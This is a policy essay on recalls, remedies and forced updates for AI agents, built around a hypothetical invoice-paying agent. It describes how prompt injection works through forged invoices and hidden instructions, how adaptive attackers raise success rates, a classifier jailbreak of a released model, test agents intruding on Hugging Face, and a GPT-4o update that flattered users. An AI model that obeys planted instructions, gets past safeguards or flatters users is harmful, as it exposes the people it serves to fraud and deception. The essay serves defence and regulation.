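Several parts of the recall procedure would need little change. A law could base the duty on the danger to users and apply it equally to downloads, server changes and new settings. It could require a free remedy, so that vendors could not reserve the repaired version for customers who pay for an upgrade. It could also forbid vendors from supplying new copies of a version with a known dangerous weakness. Tallyman's vendor could easily replace the file on its website, but it would also need to tell companies that ship Tallyman inside their own products.

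The rule on interim letters is also useful, because it stops a manufacturer from saying nothing until the repair is ready. But the 60-day limit is far too long for agents, because a criminal can send thousands of forged invoices in an afternoon and the vendor can display a warning inside the product within minutes. Some new cars already show recall messages on the dashboard screen when the driver starts the car, and repeat them if the driver doesn't respond.

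Completion rates are harder to measure for agents than for cars. Each car has a unique identification number and, usually, a registered owner, but a vendor may know only about the copies of its agent that contact its servers. Suppose 10,000 copies of Tallyman contact the server and 9,500 of them have the update, so the vendor reports a completion rate of 95%. If another 5,000 copies never contact the server and none of them has the update, the true rate is 63%. Vendors should therefore report how many copies they can see, how they estimated the rest, and which copies they excluded as inactive. For self-hosted agents, vendors may be unable to estimate even a rough total.

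For a hosted agent, the completion rate is nearly useless, because it reaches 100% as soon as the vendor changes its servers. A regulator would learn more from how much of the risk the change removed. NHTSA can investigate this for cars because it has engineers, a test centre and the power to demand data. An agent regulator that collected only completion figures could not, and by that measure it would have counted Tesla's Autopilot recall as a success.

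A basic test for an agent would run the same attacks against the old and new versions. Suppose an attack on Tallyman succeeded in 30% of tries before the update and in 3 of 100 afterwards. The update appears to have removed 90% of the risk from that attack. But with only 100 tries, the new success rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the reduction could be from about 72% to 98%. Running a few thousand tries would narrow the range and cost little. The tester would also have to reword the attack, since criminals will reword it as soon as the old version stops working.

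## Agents that cannot be fully repaired

A recall depends on the maker having a remedy. Anthropic fixed the folder error in Claude Code by correcting a single comparison. No vendor has an equivalent fix for prompt injection, so a law that copied the car recall would require companies to supply something that doesn't exist. Lawmakers would have to decide which partial remedies are acceptable and what should happen when none is.

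### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so Tallyman's model handles a forger's invoice the same way as the vendor's standing instructions. The vendor can put markers around the invoice or train the model to prioritize the standing instructions. But the markers are just more text, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the invoice. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, regards such methods as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that has none.

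He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with wide powers that an outsider tricks into acting on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only make attacks rarer and less damaging. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that the nature of the attack makes it hard to give guarantees that hold every time.

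### Attack rates against the agents of 2026

Some recent test results are close to perfect, but they don't rule out successful attacks in real use. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. It could be higher still, because criminals don't pick their attacks at random.

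Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested what happens when the attacker gets better. The team, from Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which planted text tried to make a model use a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. When three weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of them within 150 tries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon itself wrote the attacks, the results were worse for every model:

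| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, first 150 tries | Scenarios resisted, all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to people who use finished products. The planted goals were harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading, and a model might have refused something plainly criminal. The team had also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, an attacker limited to 25 tries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. Still, Gemini 4 Argon appeared immune in one test and vulnerable in the next, although only the attacker had changed. A safety certificate based on the first test would have been out of date as soon as criminals had access to a stronger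 attacking model.

Waiting for more capable models may not be enough. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, covered 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. Strengthening the model's instructions was the best single defence tested, but its effect on how well the agents did their work varied by model.

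### Why blocking known attacks is not enough

After receiving a report of a successful attack, a vendor can add a filter that recognises the planted text. David C warns against relying on such filters, because an attacker can rephrase the text in endless ways.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rephrasing helps attackers. The researchers collected planted instructions that a browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026, added others from an earlier benchmark, and tested a sample on seven agents in a sandbox. Repeated word for word, the instructions worked on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each failed instruction based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the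 other five.

A vendor that tested only the original wording could therefore have advertised 96% protection for an agent that a persistent attacker would usually beat. Normally, a forger who emails the bakery can't see how Tallyman responds, which makes it harder to revise the attack. But the forger could buy a copy of Tallyman and practice on it.

The agents resisted some kinds of attack better than others. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks succeeded 41% of the time when they aimed to corrupt an answer, but only 8% when they aimed to change something, such as a file or a message. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. A single success rate can therefore obscure whether attacks led to misleading summaries or stolen payments.

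Broader filters use another model to check pages for attacks, but they also block harmless pages. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for planted instructions, it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. A small detector they trained for this task wrongly flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the page format.

Even a 5% false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 pages, 100 of which contain an attack, and its filter catches 95% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean pages. The filter will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Users who have to review every alarm will soon stop looking carefully.

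Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In about three-quarters of cases where a model followed planted instructions, the same model had identified them as an attack in a separate test.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Another kind of defence limits what planted text can influence. One of the best-known designs, CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planning model writes a program setting out the steps and tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot change the plan.

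In Tallyman, the planning model could write "extract the amount, find the matching order, ask for approval, pay" before either model opened the invoice. A hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the owner's email would then have no effect, because the plan contains no such step. In a standard set of tests, CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences, such as marking the untrusted text, and made the agent only modestly less useful.

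Even with CaMeL, a hidden line in the invoice might cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number, so Tallyman would need a separate rule about new bank details. The design is also awkward for open-ended requests. If the owner tells an agent to "deal with whatever the accountant asks for in this email", the agent can't make a full plan until it has read the email.

David C recommends that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. He credits this principle to an online discussion. Under this rule, Tallyman could not make a payment while reading a stranger's invoice. The rule would protect the bakery well but remove much of the reason for buying Tallyman.

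### A ladder of lesser remedies

If a vendor cannot remove a weakness, it can restrict the product until the danger is tolerable. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a scheme for doing this with the most capable AI models. They listed five kinds of measure: restricting who can use a model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, and shutting it down. They had catastrophes in mind, such as help with biological weapons, but most of the measures also suit an agent that pays forged invoices. With the addition of a warning and human approval, they form a ladder that runs roughly from mild to severe:

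| Remedy | What Tallyman's vendor could do | Cost to the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell customers that invoices may contain hidden instructions | Time spent checking payments |
| Narrower permissions | Let the agent read only invoices from known suppliers | New suppliers need manual handling |
| Human approval | Ask the owner to confirm every payment | Constant interruptions |
| Disabled tool | Switch off payments but keep matching invoices to orders | Staff pay every bill themselves |
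| Restricted users | Keep payments only for customers that pass a security check | A small firm may lose the feature altogether |
| Rollback | Return everyone to an earlier version | Newer features disappear and old weaknesses may return |
| Withdrawal | Stop selling Tallyman and cut off its access to the model | All the automated work stops at once |

The order depends on the customer. A firm that pays three bills a week would hardly notice an approval step, but for a bookkeeper who handles payments for 300 clients, that step could be worse than a rollback. The approval step also stops being a safeguard if the bookkeeper starts approving everything without looking.

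Rollback is less attractive for prompt injection than for most faults, because an older model may be easier to mislead. For example, a vendor that rolled back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 would be using the model against which attacks succeeded more often in the Gray Swan test.

Some milder remedies rely on users to protect themselves. OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser agent to keep it logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to take whatever action their email requires. The advice is sound, but people who follow it get less out of the agent, and those who most need it may never read it.

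O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing a model becomes harder as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. Suddenly removing an established model could break other companies' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The paper recommends that developers prepare fallback systems and write the possibility of restrictions into their contracts. For Tallyman, an adequate fallback might be a daily list of unpaid bills that the bakery could use without the agent.

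Keeping a few trusted customers connected can be unsafe. In one of the paper's invented cases, attackers use a leaked model to get past another company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping access for approved customers but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It therefore removes the model for everyone until it has retrained and tested its detectors.

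Competition also discourages vendors from taking strong measures, because a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. A legal duty on every vendor would reduce this disadvantage. However, the scheme assumes that the developer controls access to the model. If the bakery ran a self-hosted agent with an open model, the maker could publish a warning and stop distributing the software, but it couldn't switch off the bakery's copy.

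### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

Under EU law, the two strongest of these measures are recall, which means getting back products that users already have, and withdrawal, which means stopping further supply. Most American car recalls involve a repair, which neither term describes.

The distinction fits agents less well than toasters. If Tallyman's vendor withdrew the agent, no new customer could download it, but the bakery's copy would keep paying forged invoices. "Getting back" that copy could only mean deleting or disabling it. If an agent is hosted, the vendor can end both new supply and existing use with one change on its servers. An order against an agent should therefore state whether it covers new customers, existing copies or both, and whether users can still retrieve their data.

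European authorities have few requirements to enforce until the Cyber Resilience Act's repair duty starts on 11 December 2027. Before then, the Act gives them little basis for removing an agent from the market just because it follows planted instructions.

Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the AI Act requires a "stop" button, or a similar way to halt a system safely, only for high-risk systems. The rules for such systems have been postponed until at least December 2027, and Tallyman is probably not high-risk. Perez also finds that laws with such provisions rarely specify who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. If Tallyman stopped halfway through a batch of payments, for example, the owner would need to know which bills it had already paid.

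### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government caused the withdrawal of two widely publicised AI models. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially dangerous help.

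Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. This was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, but developers cannot fully eliminate either.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models remained available.

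The government had in effect ordered a restriction on certain users, but the restriction became a complete withdrawal because Anthropic could not distinguish those users from others. A formally available remedy may therefore be unusable in an emergency unless the vendor has already built the means to apply it.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In later tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

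If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government disclosed no specific security finding that outsiders could compare with the company's account. The government might also have worried that a narrow bypass within three days of release would lead to a broader one. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, though nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

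The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. It had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model.

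The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Developers can sometimes reduce such blocking later, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless work. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts.

Anthropic objected to the government "recalling" its model over a narrow bypass, but the episode resembled a recall in some ways. The authorities acted on a danger in a product already in use, the maker changed the product, and every user received the changed version. Because the change reached everyone, its benefit depended entirely on how much risk the classifier removed.

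The differences are larger. Owners of recalled cars can usually keep driving while they wait for the repair, but Fable 5's users lost the model at once. The government used export controls, which govern who may have access to a technology, rather than a product safety law. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. The public therefore had no standard for judging when the danger was serious enough to justify the order or when the model was safe enough to return. "Emergency withdrawal followed by a partial repair" would be a more accurate description.

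Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest in making such orders harder to issue, but published criteria would also help a regulator defend a necessary order.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined how often people stop AI systems that cause harm, analyzing 1,213 incidents from an initial set of about 1,400. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the incidents, the models found no sign that anyone had stopped the system.

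Perez looked at what was missing in cases where someone could have stopped the system but didn't. For economic, informational and societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or a suitable institution. For physical harms and agents, it was mostly the technical means to stop the system. This suggests that a power to order vendors to disable a dangerous function would achieve little unless vendors also had to build a way to disable it.

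The 80% figure is fairly uncertain, although fixing the protocol in advance makes it harder to adjust the categories to suit a conclusion. Using two models can expose some mistakes, but both may misread an incident in the same way because language models learn from much of the same text. Incident reports can also leave out a later shutdown. If somebody had stopped the system in one in ten of the apparent "no stop" cases, the true share would be about 72%. Some harms, such as a single false statement, are also over before anyone could intervene.

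Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may resume.

A stop button alone is not enough. Perez gives the example of an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man became caught at the bottom of an escalator. For more than 20 minutes, passengers walked past without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. With an agent, people may not know that anything is wrong, or whose agent it is. When OpenAI's test agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

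Perez proposes that companies maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, and that authorities have emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. For Tallyman, the bakery could pause the agent, the vendor could disable its payments, the model developer could refuse its requests, and the bank could block the connection if nobody else responded. Having several ways to stop an agent makes it more likely that one will work, but also that somebody will stop it by mistake, so the vendor would need a quick way to restore service.

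### How much remaining risk should the law allow?

A regulator could set a maximum attack success rate, such as 1% in an approved test, but the result would depend on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon would have passed against weaker attackers and failed badly against a stronger one. The regulator would have to specify the attacker, the number of tries and the defences in use, and repeat the test as attackers improved. It should also keep some of the test attacks secret, since vendors could otherwise train their agents to resist only the attacks in the test.

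A relative standard would require each vendor to match the best defences reasonably available. It would become stricter as defences improved, but a dangerous agent could still pass if every available defence were poor. Small vendors would also struggle to match a company that can retrain its own model.

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much capability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks the technique works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. With some changes, the scale could help a regulator decide how far up the ladder a vendor should go. For agents, the first criterion would need to cover access as well as capability, because a crude attack that reaches a bank account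 can be worse than a sophisticated one that reaches a calendar. The scale ranks how dangerous a finding is, but it does not set how much danger is acceptable.

The most dependable approach for high-stakes actions is to assume the attack succeeds. A tester could replace Tallyman's model with a program that obeys every planted instruction, then check what the harness lets it do. The regulator could forbid specific outcomes, such as sending a password to a stranger or paying a new account without the owner's approval. Vendors cannot prevent prompt injection, but they can meet this standard because fixed rules in the harness do not depend on the model's judgement.

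A rough calculation shows why the limit on damage matters so much. Suppose Tallyman has 10,000 customers, each receives five malicious invoices a year, and each successful attack steals €5,000. The vendor could train the model to resist more attacks, or make the harness require secure approval for any payment above €200. Assume that owners reject every forged payment they are asked to approve, and that each successful attack under the limit steals the full €200.

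| Attacks that fool the model | Annual loss without the limit | Annual loss with the €200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €2.5 million | €100,000 |
| 2% | €5 million | €200,000 |
| 30%, after attackers adapt | €75 million | €3 million |

Cutting the success rate from 2% to 1% saves €2.5 million, while the payment limit saves €4.8 million without any improvement in the model. The limit also prevents most of the loss if attackers adapt. In practice it would save less, because some owners would approve forged payments and criminals would split large thefts into small ones. The approval screen should clearly show any change in the supplier's bank details, to help owners spot forged payments. A limit on the daily total would help against split thefts.

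Fixed limits won't work for everything an agent does. No simple rule can distinguish a helpful summary from a misleading one, and an agent that needed permission to send every email would be useless to some customers. For these functions, a regulator could accept a measured success rate if the likely harm were small or reversible, and require the vendor to publish the rate and the test conditions. The bakery could then decide whether to accept the risk to its own money. It should have less freedom to accept risks on behalf of others, such as the customers whose addresses are in its email.

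## Forced updates

If the bakery ignores a repair for Tallyman, it endangers other people as well as itself. A forger who controls the bakery's agent can redirect payments meant for the flour supplier or email everyone the bakery does business with. This danger to others is the main argument for installing repairs without asking the user.

### Offered, default and forced updates

An offered update is one the user has to install. OpenClaw's updates work this way unless the user turns on its updater. A default update installs itself unless the user has opted out, as in the standard version of Claude Code. A forced update is one the user has no practical way to refuse. Every change to a hosted agent is forced, because users can't keep running the old version on the vendor's servers. A vendor can also force an update to an installed agent by making old versions stop working.

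The Cyber Resilience Act (text on EUR-Lex) requires products, where applicable, to install security updates automatically within an appropriate time unless the user has changed that default setting. Products must notify users of updates and let them postpone installation, and the way to opt out must be clear and easy to use. The Act's introduction adds that users should be able to approve the installation as a final step. With that step, a bakery owner who never clicks "approve" would be offered the update but would not get it.

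The rule does not cover products meant mainly as components of other products. It also exempts products that users would not reasonably expect to update automatically, including those for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings. The vendor of a coding agent for build systems could plausibly claim this exemption, although Guan and Meged aimed their attacks at such agents. Tallyman, which is sold to small firms, would probably have to update itself.

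The update rule applies from 11 December 2027 and, like most of the Act, generally exempts products already on the market by then. The Act never obliges a user to accept an update, but refusing one can mean going without security fixes. Recital 40 of the Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets manufacturers that have released a substantially modified version limit security updates to the latest one. They may do so only if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their systems. A customer with a pinned version of Tallyman might therefore have to accept new features to get a repair.

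### When compulsion is the wrong tool

*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models why users may leave a fix uninstalled and what might persuade them to install it. As in Choi, Fershtman and Gandal's model, users skip a fix when installing it would cost them more than they expect to lose in an attack. In August and Tunca's model, the risk of an attack also grows with the number of other unpatched users, because malicious software spreads among them. Each user weighs only their own cost and risk, so too many leave the fix uninstalled.

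The model compares four policies: leaving the choice to users, making the fix mandatory, paying a rebate to people who install it, and taxing use of the software. For commercial software, a rebate works best when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high. If either is low, leaving the choice to users works best. For free software, a tax usually works best, but a rebate is better when both the cost and the risk are low. Mandatory patching is not the best policy in any of these cases. Tunca and August (2004) concluded in an earlier draft that it generally lowers both the vendor's profits and the total benefit to society.

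A simplified example shows why. Suppose Tallyman is free and has 1,000 customers, whose valuations of it are spread evenly from €0 to €1,000. An unpatched customer's chance of being successfully attacked is half the share of customers who are unpatched, and an attack destroys Tallyman's entire value to that customer. If installing the fix takes €80 worth of work, the 400 customers who value Tallyman least skip it. Their chance of an attack is then 20%, so a customer who values Tallyman at €400 expects to lose €80 by skipping the fix, which equals the value of the work needed to install it.

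| Policy | Customers who give up Tallyman | Customers without the fix | Successful attacks | Total benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fix, €80 of work | 0 | 400 | 80 | €436,000 |
| Mandatory fix, €80 of work | 80 | 0 | 0 | €423,200 |
| Optional fix, €10 of work | 0 | 141 | 10 | €490,700 |
| Mandatory fix, €10 of work | 10 | 0 | 0 | €490,050 |

Forcing people to install the fix stops the attacks, but it makes hundreds of them do work that is a greater burden than the attacks would have been. Making the fix easier to install helps far more. Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches* reports that Tunca gave vendors much the same advice, which was to spend money on patches that are reliable and easy to install.

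However, the example leaves out everyone who doesn't use Tallyman, and including them can reverse the result. When the fix takes €10 of work, forcing the update costs customers about €650 in total and prevents ten attacks. Forcing it is worthwhile if each attack costs outsiders more than about €65. One unpaid flour bill or one infected release from a hijacked coding agent would exceed that. The case for forcing updates is much stronger for an agent that can pay suppliers or publish software than for one that only summarises its owner's notes.

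One compromise is to charge people for the right to refuse updates. In *Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity*, August and colleagues proposed selling software in two versions, a cheaper one that updates itself and a more expensive one whose owner decides when to patch. They compared this to vaccination requirements for schoolchildren, but called it milder because anyone could still pay to opt out. A large firm that tests every update would buy the more expensive version, while most people who neglect updates would probably take the discount.

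August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, modelled this idea and found that it greatly reduced the number of unpatched users while raising the vendor's profit. But society as a whole can lose when automatic patching is cheap, partly because the vendor's prices drive some customers away. This is a serious drawback for agents, because automatic patching is cheap for many of them. A fee for refusing would also fit poorly with the EU's requirement of an easy opt-out.

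### How much automatic updating helps

In 2009, Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared how quickly users of four web browsers updated in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*. They used Google's web logs, which showed the browser version used for each visit. Within 21 days of a new release, 97% of active Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself without asking, Firefox downloaded the update but asked the user to confirm it, and Opera left most of the work to the user.

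The browsers' users differed in other ways too, and Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome. But the gap between Chrome and Opera is too large for these factors to explain. Firefox's 85% also suggests that much of the gain comes from handling updates for users, even if they keep a choice. That supports the EU's default rule at least as much as it supports forced updates.

Without automatic updates, attackers often have many unpatched computers to target. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues followed ten common programs on 8.4 million computers. When a working exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the fix. August, Dao and Kim give the example of WannaCry, which struck more than 200,000 computers in 2017, two months after Microsoft released the fix. A month later, another malicious program, NotPetya, spread through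 the same weakness.

### From months to minutes

The case for forced updates is stronger if attackers are getting faster. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a September report by Google's threat researchers, examines how AI is changing the pace of attacks. Attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the same analysis, gives the totals as 141 from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025.

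Attacks that began before the vendor knew of the weakness rose only from 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, attacks on weaknesses that were already public and patched rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. These are the attacks that faster updates could prevent. One group of attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

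Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and turn them into attacks, but they did not measure this. Most of the rise also concerns ordinary software. The researchers tracked more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for running agents, and could confirm attacks on only a handful. But the danger may be growing. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warned that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks.

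*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), a first-hand account by an open-source maintainer, describes a much faster response. In August, Madhavapeddy publicly posted a fix for a flaw in cohttp, a web library, that let outsiders read files they should not have had access to. He posted it so that other programmers could review it. About ten minutes later, his web server began receiving requests that matched the flaw. His own AI agent had needed less than a minute to build a working attack. The repaired version had not yet been released, so even a forced update would have come too late.

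This evidence comes from one server, and attackers constantly try similar file-reading tricks across the internet, so the timing could be a coincidence. He also cites cases that don't depend on that server's logs. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, nine hours after its advisory, and one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after 20 hours.

Madhavapeddy also cites a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, down from about 63 days in 2018–19. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch came out. The figure is a poor guide to how fast users need to install a patch, because weaknesses that attackers found long before the vendor did can lower the average, and no update, forced or not, prevents attacks that happen before it is released.

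### Agents their makers cannot update

OpenClaw released a version on 29 January 2026 that fixed a flaw letting attackers take over the agent. Several security companies then scanned the internet for copies that strangers could reach:

| Scan | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 exposed copies, without a count of unpatched ones |
| Hunt.io | 3 February | More than 17,500 exposed copies vulnerable to the flaw |
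| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 exposed copies, with 12,812 open to remote takeover |

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) and Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) are first-hand reports. The SecurityScorecard results come from news coverage. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives the 12,812 figure, and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) gives the date of SecurityScorecard's report.

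The headline about 40,000 vulnerable agents is misleading because many of those copies were exposed but not shown to be open to takeover. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable, but the 12,812 copies found open to takeover are only 32% of the 40,214 exposed. The 63% must be based on a different total or include other weaknesses.

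The SecurityScorecard report appeared 11 days after the fix, so it can't show how many owners would have updated eventually. People who expose an agent to the internet, against the project's advice, are probably also slower than average to update. Even so, having thousands of unpatched copies after 11 days is dangerous, because attackers sometimes need only four days, or even nine hours, to exploit a flaw.

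The problem lasted longer with Flowise, an open-source tool for building agents. Its developers fixed a maximum-severity flaw in September 2025. In April 2026, the security company VulnCheck reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw and that more than 12,000 copies of Flowise were reachable from the internet. The number at risk was probably lower, because that count didn't exclude patched copies. But the attackers evidently expected some copies to remain unpatched more than six months after the fix.

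### Putting the duty on users

The United States government has made some users responsible for installing fixes. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. CISA lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. A directive from November 2021 ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with listed vulnerabilities by set dates, normally within two weeks for recent ones. An agency that cannot fix a product in time must remove it from its network.

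This approach suits large organisations because an agency, unlike the vendor, knows which of its systems it can restart during working hours. The duty also covers self-hosted software that no vendor can update, and it concentrates effort on weaknesses that attackers use. That focus matters because of the volume of disclosures. According to Greig, vendors and researchers published more than 67,000 new CVE records in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

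Such a duty would work badly for the bakery, which has nobody to read the catalogue, and a fine for missing a deadline would only punish it for having no IT department. The catalogue also cannot list weaknesses without CVE numbers, such as those for which Guan received bounties. The duty would be more reasonable for a firm that runs agents for hundreds of clients, like Tallyman's bookkeeper.

### When the update does the damage

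On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its software on Windows computers. About 8.5 million machines crashed, and many could not restart. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that could not start could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

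Some customers had stayed one or two versions behind to avoid this kind of accident. This did not help, because the version setting applied only to the main program and not to the frequently updated files that specified what it should look for. Similarly, a programmer who pins the version of an agent's harness, such as Claude Code's, may still receive a new model or new settings from the vendor's servers.

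An update channel is also a valuable target for attackers. NotPetya reached its first victims through a hijacked update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread to computers that lacked Microsoft's fix. A firm that installed updates promptly would have been protected against that spread, but if it used M.E.Doc, it would also have been exposed to the hijacked update.

Coding agents have already had similar incidents. In July 2025, an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant included instructions, inserted by an intruder, to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said a mistake in the code had kept them from running. In February 2026, someone with a stolen publishing key released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines. The unauthorised version stayed available for about eight hours.

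A user who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided the Cline incident and still patched BeyondTrust's software before the first known attack, but would have patched marimo and Langflow too late. Because no single delay is safe in every case, there is reason to let experienced users choose their own, but also to doubt that an inexperienced user, such as the bakery, could choose well.

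People may also have good reasons to refuse a particular update. In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration approved new software for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers that a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed. Installing it took about three minutes in a clinic. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance of a complete loss of function, or about 14 devices if all were updated. There were no known attacks on patients. The agency left the decision to patients and their doctors, and many declined.

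Patients who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat had the most to lose from a failed update, and refusing it was sensible for some of them. Agent updates will rarely be fatal, but a hospital that uses an agent to order medicines should be able to postpone an update until staff are ready to work without the agent.

Updates can also change behaviour that users rely on. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged doubtful ideas, and ChatGPT users could not refuse the change. The company's tests and small-scale trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version three days after the release.

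A small change in how an agent handles invoices may be harder to notice than a chatbot's flattery. If a new model made Tallyman slightly more willing to trust new bank details, the bakery might pay a fraudster and find out only when its flour supplier reported a missing payment. Some developers eventually retire old versions of a model but let business customers call a fixed version until then, which gives Tallyman's vendor time to test the next one.

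### What a forced update can reach

A legal power to force updates would have very different effects on different products:

| Product | What the vendor can change without consent | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Model, harness and the vendor's own instructions, for everyone at once | Outside tools, leaked passwords and payments already made |
| Installed agent with automatic updates | The same, although the harness may change only at the next start | Copies that are switched off or offline |
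| Installed agent on a pinned version | Any model on the vendor's servers; the harness only if the vendor blocks old versions | Old copies that run without the vendor's servers |
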